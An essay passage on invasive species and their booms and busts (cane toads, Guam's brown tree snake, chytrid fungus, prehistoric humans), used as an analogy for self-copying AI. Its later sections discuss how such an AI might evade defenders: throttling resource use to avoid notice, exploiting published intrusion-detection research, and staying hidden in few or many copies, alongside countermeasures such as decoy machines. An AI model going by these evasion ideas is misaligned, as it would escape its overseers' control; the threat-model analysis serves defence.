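People brought the cane toad (*Rhinella marina*) to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. It failed to control the beetles but spread across tropical Australia as far as the north-west. The toad did its worst damage by poisoning animals that ate it, because many of Australia's native predators had no experience of anything like it.

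Large monitor lizards and freshwater crocodiles die after eating cane toads. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) report in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that some freshwater crocodile populations have fallen by more than 70%. Within a species, some animals are more likely to die than others. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that the toads have changed the mix of sexes, body sizes, and bold and shy animals in affected predator populations.

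Some native animals have adapted. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* describes three changes in red-bellied blacksnakes after toads arrived. The snakes became less likely to try to eat a toad, less sensitive to the poison, and less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them. The last change helps because a snake with a relatively small head can eat only small toads, which carry less poison.

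Predators can adapt to toads quickly by learning or slowly by evolving. An animal that gets sick from a small toad and survives may avoid toads from then on, whereas evolution takes generations, as it did in Australia's rabbits. The ability to learn can also evolve. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that fish from places with toads learn to avoid them better than other fish do.

That study appeared in 2013, so if the difference evolved in response to toads, it took at most 78 years, and probably less, since toads reached most places long after 1935. Seventy-eight years is 26 generations for a species that breeds at three years old, but only six or seven for one that breeds at twelve. Large, slow-breeding predators therefore have the least chance of evolving a defence before their numbers collapse.

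People can speed up the learning. Ward-Fear and colleagues put out 2,395 baits in four gorge systems in north-western Australia, using toad carcasses with the poison removed and a chemical that causes nausea added. Wild crocodiles soon left these baits alone but kept eating chicken baits, so they had learned to avoid toads in particular. A real toad often kills a crocodile before it can learn, whereas a crocodile survives eating a bait and can learn from it, provided that the baits are put out before the toads arrive.

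None of this necessarily reduces the number of toads, because a crocodile that refuses to eat toads protects itself but doesn't kill them. Enemy accumulation would require predators that kill toads and survive, perhaps because they tolerate the poison or eat only the less toxic parts. As in the Hudson River, native species can partly recover while the invader stays common.

### What went wrong

Both agents had diets far too broad for the job. The wolfsnail eats most kinds of snail, and the toad eats almost any small animal it can swallow. When anyone tested the wolfsnail before a release, they often checked only whether it would eat giant African snails. Those tests didn't show what else it would eat, or whether it would eat enough giant African snails to reduce their population.

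Better diet tests might have kept the wolfsnail off the islands. But because these tests measure what an agent eats, they could easily have missed the toad's worst effect, which was poisoning its predators.

Both agents also reproduced and spread without further help, which is the main attraction of biological control. According to a technical report from the Convention on Biological Diversity, poisoning a widespread invader or removing it by hand gives only short-lived, local benefits, so people have to pay for it indefinitely. An established control agent keeps working for free, sometimes across a continent.

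The drawback is that nobody can recall a control agent after releasing it, and one that has spread through the forests of a mountainous island is effectively permanent. Even a small snail population is hard to remove. Florida eradicated its first giant African snails in 1975, nine years after they arrived, and it took more than 67,000 hours of work. People who release self-spreading software to fight other software also face the problem of recalling it.

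Not everyone has learned these lessons. Officials deliberately released the New Guinea flatworm in three island groups, beginning with the Philippines in 1981. It has since turned up in 28 island groups, as well as in mainland Asia and the United States, mostly because people accidentally move it in soil and plants. In 2016, the Solomon Islands government's biosecurity agency was promoting it as a way to control giant African snails and spreading it to new areas.

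### How host-specificity testing works

Modern programmes try to choose agents with high host specificity, which attack the target and very little else. Before asking to release an insect, researchers keep it in quarantine and offer it a range of species that it might meet in the new region. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes how they compare each species with the target by recording how often the insect attacks it, whether the insect's young can develop on or in it, and how healthy the resulting adults are.

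The tests distinguish an agent's specificity, which is how strongly it prefers one species to another, from its host range, which is how many species it can use at all. Host range matters more for safety, because an insect could strongly prefer the target but still be able to live on five native species, and it might turn to those when the target became scarce.

Researchers can't test every native species, but the risk to plants is fairly predictable. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, a 2014 review, 77% of the recorded cases in which a weed-control agent affected another plant involved a plant from the weed's own family, and about half involved one from the same genus. Testing the weed's closest relatives first should therefore reveal most of the risk.

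### The safety record of tested specialists

The same review covers 512 agents that people had released against weeds. Its categories run from no known effect on other plants to massive harm:

| Worst known effect on other plants | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor, with no fall in the plant's population | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate to massive, with harm to the plant's population | 4 | 0.8% |

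All the seriously affected plants were thistles or cacti in the same genus as the target weed. Only two of the four harmful insects had been deliberately released in the places where they did the damage. Those releases were in 1969 and 1974, when safety standards were lower. According to the review, the harm from them was predictable, so current tests would probably have stopped both.

The true share of harmful agents may be higher than 0.8%, because harm can go unrecorded when nobody looks for it. If researchers had properly checked only half of the agents and the rest were equally risky, the share would be about 1.6%. That would still be a good record, unlike the wolfsnail's.

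The figures don't apply to agents released against insects. Testing which species predatory and parasitic insects will attack is a more recent practice, and many older agents were released without it. Some of those agents have significantly harmed native insects, though critics have sometimes overstated the damage. For decades the standard example of an extinction caused by biological control was Fiji's coconut moth, but a later investigation concluded that the moth was probably neither native to Fiji nor extinct.

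In *Transforming entomology to adapt to global concerns*, a collection of student debates, one team argued that host-specificity tests alone can't predict a control agent's effects, and that an agent may be impossible to remove once it is established. The cane toad supports both points. An agent could also harm native species indirectly, for example by becoming food for a predator that then attacks them more often.

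### Safe agents often fail

A safe agent isn't necessarily effective. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills, 2018) discusses the planned introduction of specialist enemies from a pest's region of origin, which is deliberate enemy accumulation. This approach has had some famous successes. An Australian ladybird controlled the cottony cushion scale, an insect pest, in California, and a South American wasp controlled the cassava mealybug in Africa.

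Most introductions fail, however. Mills cites failure rates of 74% for enemies used against insects and related pests and 62% for those used against weeds, with little evidence that success has become more common. Some agents never establish themselves. Others do, but the pest population makes up for the losses they cause.

The two sets of weed figures together suggest that 100 releases would produce about 38 agents that achieved at least some control and roughly one that seriously harmed other plants. The estimate is rough because the two sets cover different groups of agents. It also counts all serious harms equally, although a reduced thistle population is a much smaller loss than dozens of extinct snail species.

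A successful control agent can also become less effective over time. In New Zealand, a parasitic wasp controlled the Argentine stem weevil, a crop pest, but the weevil evolved resistance in as little as seven years. The wasp may have been unable to adapt as quickly because it reproduces asexually, while the weevil reproduces sexually and so keeps producing new combinations of genes for selection to act on.

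People deciding whether to release an enemy against a pest often have to choose between a specialist that will probably do too little and a generalist that could attack many other species. The evidence strongly favours the specialist. If it fails, people can try something else, whereas a generalist that fails leaves them with a second invader.

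## The brown tree snake and the amphibian chytrid fungus: extinctions before any decline

The rosy wolfsnail became scarce on several islands only after it had eaten most of their tree snails. The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*) did much the same to the birds of Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, after arriving there by accident. A fungus that kills frogs has probably driven even more species extinct, and many of the surviving species are still declining.

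### A snake that few people noticed

Brown tree snakes are native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. They reached Guam in the late 1940s, probably as stowaways in military equipment salvaged after the Second World War. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* puts the number of founders at ten or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female. The snakes hunt at night, live mostly in trees and hide well, so they spread for about two decades before many people paid attention.

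By the early 1980s Guam had an estimated two million brown tree snakes. Growing from two snakes to two million takes about 20 doublings, or one every 21 months for 35 years. Females usually carry only three to eight eggs and don't seem to breed often, so the population probably grew because so few snakes died.

*Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* reports densities of more than 50 snakes per hectare. Estimates for the best habitats exceed 100, but researchers extrapolated these from the number of snakes caught in the 1980s. Large snakes elsewhere average about two per hectare.

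### The loss of Guam's birds

When Guam's birds began to disappear, people suspected a disease. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* describes how the island's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge, a specialist in bird diseases, to find it. She searched the forests with other pathologists and pesticide experts but found nothing.

Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, blamed the snake instead. The birds' range had shrunk as the snake's range grew. She also put out traps baited with birds, and snakes attacked the bait heavily where wild birds had declined but rarely or never where bird numbers were stable. The neighbouring islands of Saipan, Tinian and Rota, which have a similar climate but no established snake population, still have fairly healthy bird populations. This evidence makes a strong case, even though nobody could run a controlled experiment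 on a whole island.

The snake eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding bird species, including 10 of the 12 forest species. According to *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds*, the native insect-eating birds had disappeared from most of the island by the mid-1980s, about 40 years after the snake arrived. Native bats and lizards also declined or vanished.

The conservation group Island Conservation (2026) lists one of the lost forest species and one subspecies as extinct everywhere, and another species and subspecies as extinct in the wild. The other six have disappeared only from Guam. The two survivors are a starling and a cave-nesting swiftlet. The starlings live mainly on an air base where people trap the snakes, and the swiftlets in three caves.

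*Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) found that bird species lasted longer if they were large or laid many eggs at a time, though large size only delayed their disappearance. Large clutches may have helped by letting species replace more of their losses.

### A forest without birds

Guam's forests also depended on the birds to spread their seeds. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* (2017) reports that the islands' main type of undisturbed forest has about 45 native tree species, and that birds are the main seed carriers for around 70% of them. Without birds, most seeds fall under the parent tree. Early results from the University of Washington showed that seedlings on the other islands were two to three times farther from the nearest adult tree than seedlings on Guam.

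The growth of new trees on Guam may have fallen by as much as 92%, according to Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* (2017). Guam may also differ from neighbouring islands for reasons other than the snake, such as typhoons and introduced hoofed animals. But adult trees can stand for decades after their seedlings stop surviving, so much of the damage may not be visible yet.

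The loss of birds also affected smaller animals. Birds had kept spider numbers down. *Landscape-level bird loss increases the prevalence of honeydew-producing insects and non-native ants* links the birds' disappearance to an increase in sap-feeding insects and the introduced ants that live on the insects' sugary waste, so the snake had made the island better for other invaders.

### A partial decline from hunger

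Snakes all over Guam suddenly became thinner in the early 1980s, as most of their native prey disappeared. By the mid-1990s their population was about half its peak, and it showed no clear trend over the next ten years or so. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* reports that many adult snakes don't seem to be breeding, perhaps because they can't find enough food.

Enemies had little to do with this decline. Cats, dogs and pigs kill some of the snakes, but nearly all the deaths researchers recorded involved starvation and low body weight. Biologists looked in the snake's native range for enemies to release on Guam, but found no predator that specializes in eating it and no parasite or disease known to reduce its numbers. King cobras eat brown tree snakes, but they would be unwelcome on Guam. Cane toads already live on the island, and their poison has had no apparent effect on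 the snakes.

Enemy release is a doubtful explanation for the boom, since enemies don't seem to limit the snake in its native range. Research on those enemies is limited, so they may matter more than anyone has noticed. But Guam had plenty of prey with no evolved defences against such a snake, which would explain most of what happened.

The partial decline has done little to help the birds, because there are still enough snakes to stop the lost birds from re-establishing themselves. If a good patch of forest once had 100 snakes per hectare, half of that is still 25 times the usual density for a large snake.

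### Why the snakes outlasted the birds

The snakes survived the loss of the birds because they had other food, much of it also introduced by people. Young snakes eat lizards, including an introduced skink, and adults now live largely on rats and mice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest has 10,000 birds and 100 snakes. Each snake kills 1% of the birds per year, and the bird population would otherwise grow by 0.3 per head per year. The population then changes by 0.3 − 1, or −0.7 per head per year, which halves it roughly every year. After about 13 years, one bird is left. As long as the snakes can live on lizards and rodents, the death rate per bird stays the same however rare the birds become.

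Now suppose that the snakes eat only birds, and that each snake has to catch 20 a year for snake births to keep up with deaths. Because a snake catches 1% of the birds each year, that takes a population of 2,000 birds. With fewer birds, the snakes start to decline, which gives the birds a chance to recover. This break-even number of birds is m/(ea) in the earlier model of two plants with shared enemies.

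A specialist therefore usually declines before its prey disappears. But snakes can take a long time to starve, and a very efficient specialist could reduce its prey to a handful before its own numbers fell. Chance events could then kill the remaining few, especially in a small, isolated place.

*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) describes a specialist predator, the comb jelly *Beroe*, that seems to have reached a balance with its prey. The prey is another comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a drifting predator that reached the Black Sea in ships' ballast water and exploded in number in 1989. Anchovies declined sharply because *Mnemiopsis* ate both their larvae and their food. Over the next three years, *Mnemiopsis* fell about fivefold and anchovy catches recovered. *Beroe*, which eats almost nothing except *Mnemiopsis*, arrived in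 1997, and *Mnemiopsis* declined sharply again in 1999. Both now persist at low numbers. This is a good example of an invader declining after its enemy arrives, though the first and larger recovery of the anchovies came before *Beroe* did.

In the model Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg use, a generalist predator that destroys its best prey can survive on poorer food until a competitor, a disease or some other change pushes it out. An observer may then blame a disease that the predator would have withstood when food was plentiful. They suggest that lionfish in the Gulf of Mexico may fit this pattern, since lionfish can eliminate their prey and their numbers kept falling after the skin disease had peaked.

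Signal crayfish in Sweden are another possible case. People stocked this North American species in 44 lakes, where it usually multiplied quickly and then levelled off. About 41% of those populations later collapsed, after an average of 10.8 years, and did not recover. Researchers suggested that the crayfish had exhausted their food, having ruled out predatory eels and crayfish plague.

When researchers revisited 150 sites in New Zealand that had been infested with Argentine ants, the ants had disappeared from 40% of them. Those populations had lasted between 10 and 18 years. They collapsed early enough that other ants recovered.

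These cases are only suggestive. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose well-studied invasions that matched their theory at least in part, and they acknowledge that only a systematic review would show how common the pattern is.

### A fungus with many hosts

Diseases with several host species can work in a similar way. The amphibian chytrid fungus (*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*) infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and causes the disease chytridiomycosis. It probably came from Asia, and people helped spread it around the world. The fungus is therefore both an invader and an enemy of the native frogs it infects.

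*Witnessing extinction in real time* is a biologist's first-hand account of returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996. The weather and habitat were ideal for frogs, but she found fewer than before in some streams, and many of those she caught died in her hands. Over the following weeks, her team found dozens of dead and dying animals. Scientists had not yet described the chytrid fungus.

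By then amphibians had been disappearing for years. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* recounts an early debate about whether some of these declines were just natural fluctuations. Few people had monitored amphibians over long periods before 1980, so it was hard to tell.

In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) concluded that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species worldwide, or 6.5% of all described amphibian species. A related fungus, found in 2013, accounted for one of these declines. Not counting species presumed extinct, 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before scientists discovered the disease.

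The table shows what had become of the 501 species. The figures for stable species and unknown trends come from subtracting the other categories.

| Status of the species | Number |
|---|---|
| Extinct in the wild, or presumed so | 90 |
| Still declining | 197 |
| Neither declining nor recovering | 35 |
| Early signs of recovery | 60 |
| Trend unknown | 119 |

Most of the 60 recovering species had only small increases in individual populations. A typical species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovering at all.

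The chytrid fungus can keep spreading after one host species becomes rare, because it infects many kinds of amphibian, including some that carry it without dying out, and it can persist in the environment. The last few frogs of a species can still catch it from neighbouring animals of another species. The tawny crazy ants' parasite had only one host, and it had to reach nearly every nest before that host became scarce.

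Species suffered most if they were large, stayed close to permanent water, or lived in consistently wet places, where the fungus doesn't dry out. Large amphibians generally take longer to mature, so they have fewer young to make up for the deaths. Wide-ranging species did better, perhaps because part of their range was unsuitable for the fungus. The loss of a population may also be easier to notice when the species lives in only a few places.

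The fungus has spread widely in Asia, Africa, Europe and North America, but researchers have linked far fewer declines to it there. Amphibians in some of these regions may have lived with the fungus long enough to evolve defences, or the conditions may suit it less. In parts of Asia and Africa, declines may have gone unrecorded.

### The dispute over the number

The figure of 501 is less certain than it looks. Scheele and colleagues scored each species by how strongly the evidence linked its decline to the disease. Only 4.6% had the best evidence, from sampling before and after the decline. The evidence was correlational for 83.8% and expert opinion alone for 11.6%.

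Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce these scores from the published data but couldn't for more than half of the species. For many, the only evidence they found was expert opinion. About 22% of the relevant entries in the data table were blank or unclear, and a survey of expert opinions was the only reference for 21 species scored as having better evidence. Even among the 23 species with the highest score, more than three-quarters had references that did not clearly support that score.

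In *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020), Scheele and colleagues replied that the table was never meant to contain all their evidence. They had used 454 references and the knowledge of specialists who had worked with the species. They argued that the stricter approach cast doubt even on some of the best-documented declines, such as the collapse of salamanders in northern Europe, and would favour regions with more money for research. A source written before anyone knew about the fungus can still be useful. In 1989, for example, a researcher noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later work showed that the disease was involved.

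The reply gives good reasons for using expert judgement, but readers still can't check the individual judgements, which was the main complaint. It seems best to treat 501 as an informed estimate. The critics don't dispute that the fungus has devastated amphibians, and the case for that doesn't depend on every entry in the table being correct.

### When a decline comes too late

An invader's decline helps a native species only if enough of that species is left to recover. In the example of the 10,000 birds, if all the snakes die in year 5, about 300 birds remain and can start to increase again. If the snakes die in year 10, nine birds remain, and a single storm could kill them. By year 14 there are probably none, so even the death of every snake would come too late to help. The hopeful argument about AI has the same weakness if self-copying systems do irreversible damage before defenders stop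 them.

The snake population also has to fall far enough for the birds to recover. With 50 snakes instead of 100, the bird population still shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per bird per year. It begins to recover only when there are fewer than 30 snakes, so a 50% decline in snakes delays the birds' extinction without preventing it.

Whether it is too late to restore a species depends on whether it survives anywhere else. If people removed the snakes from Guam, they could bring back birds that survive on other islands or in captivity, but not the species that is extinct everywhere. A frog confined to one mountain goes extinct when its last population there dies out.

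Evolution may rescue some species, as it did Australia's rabbits. Scheele and colleagues think resistance to the fungus may explain some of the recoveries they found. But a small population is less likely to contain resistant animals. If one animal in 100,000 has a protective trait, a population of 100 million rabbits would include about 1,000 with it, while a frog species with 2,000 members would have a 98% chance of including none.

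Guam is in some ways an extreme case. Its birds had no experience of a predator like the brown tree snake and nowhere on the island to escape it, and the snails eaten by the wolfsnail were similarly vulnerable. Island Conservation (2025) reports that invasive predators have contributed to the extinction of 142 species of birds, mammals and reptiles worldwide. But island losses like Guam's are a poor guide to how often an invader would eliminate a widespread species on a continent.

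Living on a continent was not enough to protect amphibians from the chytrid fungus. About three-quarters of the declines that Scheele and colleagues counted were in South America outside Brazil, or in Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. Many of the worst-affected frogs had small ranges, which left them nearly as exposed as Guam's birds.

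## Prehistoric humans: whether foresight lets an invader avoid a bust

Unlike the brown tree snakes that ate some of Guam's last birds, people can see a shortage coming and prepare for it, so an invader with human foresight might avoid the busts that other species go through. Prehistoric humans are the best available test of this idea. Their spread across South America looks much like a biological invasion, except that they travelled there by themselves instead of arriving as stowaways.

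### Two periods of growth in South America

*Post-invasion demography of prehistoric humans in South America* (Goldberg, Mychajliw and Hadly, 2016) estimates how the continent's population changed between 14,000 and 2,000 years ago, using 5,464 radiocarbon dates from 1,147 archaeological sites. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in charcoal, bone or shell, which shows roughly when the plant or animal died.

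The method assumes that more people leave more remains, so a period with many dates probably had a large population. Each date is uncertain, so the researchers converted it into a range of calendar years, some more probable than others. They merged dates from the same site within 200 years of each other so that heavily studied sites wouldn't dominate the results. This left 2,576 dates. They then added up the probabilities for each year to get a curve of relative population size.

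In the model that fitted this curve best, the population at first doubled about every 530 years. It levelled off around 9,000 years ago at 274 times its original size and fluctuated around that level for more than 3,000 years. About 5,500 years ago it began to grow again, but much more slowly, doubling about every 3,000 years. By 2,000 years ago it had reached 616 times its original size, or about 616,000 people if 1,000 founded it, and its growth showed no sign of levelling off.

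The curve also peaks about 11,000 years ago and then falls abruptly. Goldberg and colleagues were tempted to interpret this as a population that had outgrown its food supply, perhaps because the large animals were disappearing, but they did not claim it. Stanford University's *Populations of early human settlers grew like an 'invasive species'* states as fact that the population crashed after people consumed too much. It also quotes Hadly as saying that modern humanity is headed for a crash, but one dip in a noisy record is weak evidence for that forecast.

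In *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change*, Riris and Arroyo-Kalin (2019) disputed the long plateau. They used a similar number of dates, but more from Amazonia, and found three downturns, beginning about 8,600, 7,700 and 6,900 years ago and separated by short recoveries. The first began as rainfall became unusually erratic. The south of the continent, where rainfall varied least, largely escaped decline.

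The timing suggests that climate played a part. But their test compared the dates with a projection of the slow growth before 8,600 years ago, so a population that only stopped growing could also fall below the projection. Both studies find that growth resumed after about 6,000 years ago, and neither attributes the pause to enemies.

### Booms and busts among Europe's first farmers

The evidence for busts is stronger in Europe. In 2013 a team led by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan used similar methods on 12 regions of western Europe. In ten of them the population rose significantly when farming arrived and later dropped back. Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust* reports that in most regions the population fell at some point by as much as 30 to 60% from its peak, a loss comparable to that of the Black Death.

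Farming spread into central Europe about 7,500 years ago and into the northwest about 1,500 years later. Population busts followed both expansions, so a single disaster is unlikely to explain them. According to Complexity Science Hub's *Population Has Not Only Grown*, the central European decline came 300 to 500 years after the first farmers settled, and some regions emptied almost completely.

The cause is unknown. Shennan's team found no link with climate and suggested exhausted soil, disease or unsustainable growth, but called these ideas speculative. Other researchers have tested whether fighting between groups could produce the pattern. Some of the missing people may also have moved away. Assuming 25 years per generation, the decline began 12 to 20 generations after the farmers arrived, which is much further ahead than anyone plans.

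### What radiocarbon dates can miss

Researchers widely use dates to estimate population and have criticised the method almost as widely, according to *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the central Andes. They keep using it because no other measure is as readily available across so many places and periods.

*Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* lists three biases that the archaeologist John Rick identified in an early paper on the method. They concern how much material people create, how much of it survives, and how much of it archaeologists investigate.

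A count of dated sites can miss population growth when people move into larger settlements. According to Goldberg and colleagues, hunter-gatherer sites typically held 25 to 30 people, while later settled sites often held 200. Three thousand people in camps of 30 occupy 100 sites, and so do 20,000 people in villages of 200. If each site produces one date, the population can grow more than sixfold without changing the number of dates. South America's population may therefore have grown more with settled life than the curve shows.

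Decay has the opposite effect. If half of all material disappears every 5,000 years, a population that stayed the same size for 10,000 years will appear to have quadrupled. Goldberg and colleagues thought decay was a mild problem in their data, partly because the number of dates stayed flat for thousands of years. If much of the older material had decayed, the real population must have been shrinking throughout that time, which they found hard to believe across such different environments. But Riris and Arroyo-Kalin think it did shrink for part of that time, so the argument isn't decisive.

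Archaeologists are also especially keen to date the first people in a region, which can exaggerate an early boom. Converting radiocarbon years to calendar years can create false peaks and dips too. To test for this, Goldberg and colleagues ran 200 simulations of a population of constant size. The real curve varied 2.3 times as much as the average simulation, so the conversion alone probably doesn't explain the fluctuations.

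Independent evidence sometimes supports the dates. Tree rings from the American Southwest confirm a population decline that researchers had inferred from radiocarbon. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* describes a comparison of radiocarbon dates with counts of ancient dwellings. The two agreed in general but differed significantly over short periods, so rises lasting thousands of years are more trustworthy than the brief dips that could indicate busts.

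### The loss of the large mammals

People may have done more damage to other species than to their own numbers. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) reports that nearly 180 of the largest land vertebrates, those weighing at least 45 kg, disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. South America lost every herbivore heavier than a tonne.

The timing of the South American extinctions suggests that hunters were responsible. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* compares dates from the extinct animals with dates for Fishtail points, a type of stone weapon tip. The points appeared about 13,000 years ago. The animals' remains became steadily more common in the record until 12,900 years ago, then declined steeply until 11,600 years ago. The points had almost vanished by 10,900 years ago. People had reached the continent about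 2,000 years before the points appeared, but the few sites from that time suggest that their population was small.

People in the region also ate these animals regularly. *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America* (Prates, Medina and Perez, 2025) examined bones from 20 sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. At 15 of them, more than 80% of the bones came from large extinct mammals, according to Archaeology's *What Happened to South America’s Megafauna?* (2025). This doesn't establish that people killed the animals faster than the animals could breed.

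Prehistoric hunters wouldn't have had to kill many animals each year to drive a species extinct. If a population of 10,000 giant sloths can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 3% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and the last sloth dies after about 900 years.

University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* describes people arriving, overlapping with large mammals, and the mammals then dying out, in a sequence that repeated further and further south. North America's large mammals of that period were gone by 12,800 years ago, while some of South America's lasted until about 11,600 years ago. Potter, one of the researchers, called this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major factor, with climate change making its effects worse. The case resembles the one against the rosy wolfsnail, which reached different islands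 at different times, except that the climate was also changing as people spread.

Other evidence points less clearly to humans as the cause of the extinctions. In the high Andes, large mammals apparently died out before people arrived. In Australia, a cut leg bone from an extinct kangaroo had seemed to be evidence of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably cut it after it had dried out or fossilized. Cardini mentions two recent modelling studies, one of which concluded that climate caused the extinctions and the other that humans did. According to *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, the dispute is partly due to a shortage of direct dates for the extinctions.

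A combination of hunting and climate change seems the most plausible explanation. Most of these animals had survived earlier swings in climate, as Cardini points out, and people were the main new factor. But this argument is stronger for some regions than others, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

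The hunters survived the loss of their prey by eating other foods. Nautilus' *Early Americans Pioneered the Keto Diet* (2026) reports that the extinctions forced people to broaden their diet. Guam's snakes similarly turned to rats and lizards. A flexible diet can protect an invader from a bust without any foresight.

### Individual foresight and cumulative culture

A person who sees a shortage coming and plans around it is using individual foresight. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skill that build up as people learn from each other over generations. A practice that looks well planned may have come from many small improvements by people who did not foresee the result.

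An invader with foresight might avoid a bust by conserving its resources, anticipating its enemies, staying few in number or hidden until it was strong, or creating new resources. The human record supports some of these strategies much better than others. It also covers only people, so applying it to a self-copying AI requires further assumptions about the AI's abilities and goals.

### Conserving resources

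If hunters did wipe out the large mammals, they destroyed food that could have lasted indefinitely. Cardini thinks they almost certainly didn't intend to, and they may not have realised that a species could die out. The decline was also slow compared with a human life. If animal numbers fell by 99% at a steady rate between 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, each 26-year human generation had about 9% fewer animals than the one before. Hunters might easily have missed that, although local declines could have been much faster.

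Even if a band had noticed the decline, sparing a giant sloth would have left it for the next band to eat. Conservation also needed rules that neighbouring groups would follow, and such rules come more from culture than from individual foresight. Cardini accepts that people can live sustainably with other species, but notes that modern societies know how much damage they are doing and still seem unable to stop.

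People often cite Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, as a warning about failing to conserve resources. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* modelled the island's population from radiocarbon dates and favoured a model in which environmental change altered the number of people the island could support. DiNapoli and colleagues reanalysed the evidence in 2021, allowing for sampling error and irregularities in calibration, and couldn't tell the competing models apart. So the dates don't show whether the islanders ruined their own environment.

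A self-copying AI could avoid exhausting its supply of computers by using only a little of each one's capacity, so that the machine kept working and its owner had no reason to investigate. Copies with identical goals might find restraint easier than rival bands of hunters did. But if some copies changed to use more capacity, they could spread faster than the restrained ones and eventually outnumber them. Defenders could make computing power scarcer by switching off idle machines and limiting how much unfamiliar programs may use.

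### Anticipating enemies

People can prepare for enemies they know about, but the peoples of the Americas had no way to prepare for the diseases that Europeans brought. Those diseases, together with war and forced labour, killed a large part of the population. *Human-environment interaction during the Holocene in Eastern South America* finds the population crash in radiocarbon dates from all four of the states it covers in southern Brazil. The dates alone would be weak evidence, because archaeologists use radiocarbon less for recent centuries, but historical records leave no doubt about the crash. In ecological terms, these enemies arrived more than 14,000 years after the population did.

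People have also been a threat to each other. The central Andean study links peaceful relations with a stable climate and low population pressure. If crowding makes conflict more likely, a growing population creates some of its own enemies, and people have to predict what their neighbours will do as well as how their environment will change.

Individual foresight did little to protect people from new diseases. Medicine, a product of cumulative culture, eventually let people predict and prevent epidemics, but it came far too late for the first populations exposed.

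The most worrying difference between an invader with foresight and one that merely evolves is that the first could adapt before it suffers losses. A self-copying AI might start with much of the knowledge it needs to evade detection, because security researchers publish a great deal about how they detect intrusions. It could change its behaviour before anyone removed a single copy. Australia's rabbits, by contrast, became resistant to myxomatosis only because the disease killed most of those without resistance.

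But defenders can study the AI as well. Its developer can run it on an isolated network, see how it tries to copy itself, and fix the weaknesses it uses. Defenders can also keep some of their detection methods secret, so the AI would have to prepare for enemies it couldn't fully predict.

### Staying few or hidden until strong

The human record offers almost no support for this strategy. People in South America were apparently scarce for about 2,000 years before their numbers rose, but that doesn't mean they were waiting, because a small founding population that doubles every 530 years will look scarce for a long time whatever its members intend. Guam's brown tree snakes also went largely unnoticed at first, without any planning.

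The hunters also didn't need to hide their strength, because, as Potter notes, the large animals had never learned to be wary of people with such weapons. Small human populations might even have given the animals more time to learn. Neither individual foresight nor cumulative culture seems to have played a part here.

An AI might have better reasons to stay hidden, because its opponents could recognise a threat and organise against it. But this strategy has risks. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding any given copy each month, a single copy has a 28% chance of lasting a year. If there are ten copies and defenders have to find each one separately, they have only about a 4% chance of finding all ten within the year. But they will almost certainly find at least one, and they may learn from it how to find the rest.

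A hidden AI would therefore have to choose between keeping a few copies, which defenders could eliminate by luck, and keeping many, which they would probably notice. Defenders can make both options riskier by looking for unexplained activity before they have evidence of a spread. They can also set up decoy computers that no legitimate user would use, so that any attempt to enter one reveals a copy.

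### Creating new resources

South Americans were growing domesticated plants by about 9,000 years ago, but Goldberg and colleagues found that this had little effect on population until people widely settled down and relied on farming, between about 5,500 and 3,500 years ago. They found no general improvement in climate that could explain the renewed growth. Perez et al. (2017), in *Domestication and Human Demographic History in South America*, were less sure how much farming mattered and considered its effect on these populations poorly understood.

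People grew the first crops more than 3,000 years before the population growth, so foresight is unlikely to explain it. Someone who plants a seed can foresee a harvest, but not a larger continental population thousands of years later. The people who eventually depended on crops inherited plants and techniques that many generations had improved. Riris and Arroyo-Kalin suggest that cultivation also gave people a backup source of food when wild food became unreliable.

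Need may have driven some of this innovation. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that growth helped cause domestication there, reversing the usual account, in which domestication leads to growth. People may have turned to new food because they were already running short, not because they foresaw a shortage.

New resources don't always prevent a bust either, as Europe's first farmers found. Farming can solve a food shortage, but by itself it doesn't protect a population from its enemies. In the equation used earlier for an invader and its enemies, farming raises the carrying capacity, K. Doubling K in the original example doubles the population that survives alongside 50 enemies, but 100 enemies still wipe it out, however large K becomes.

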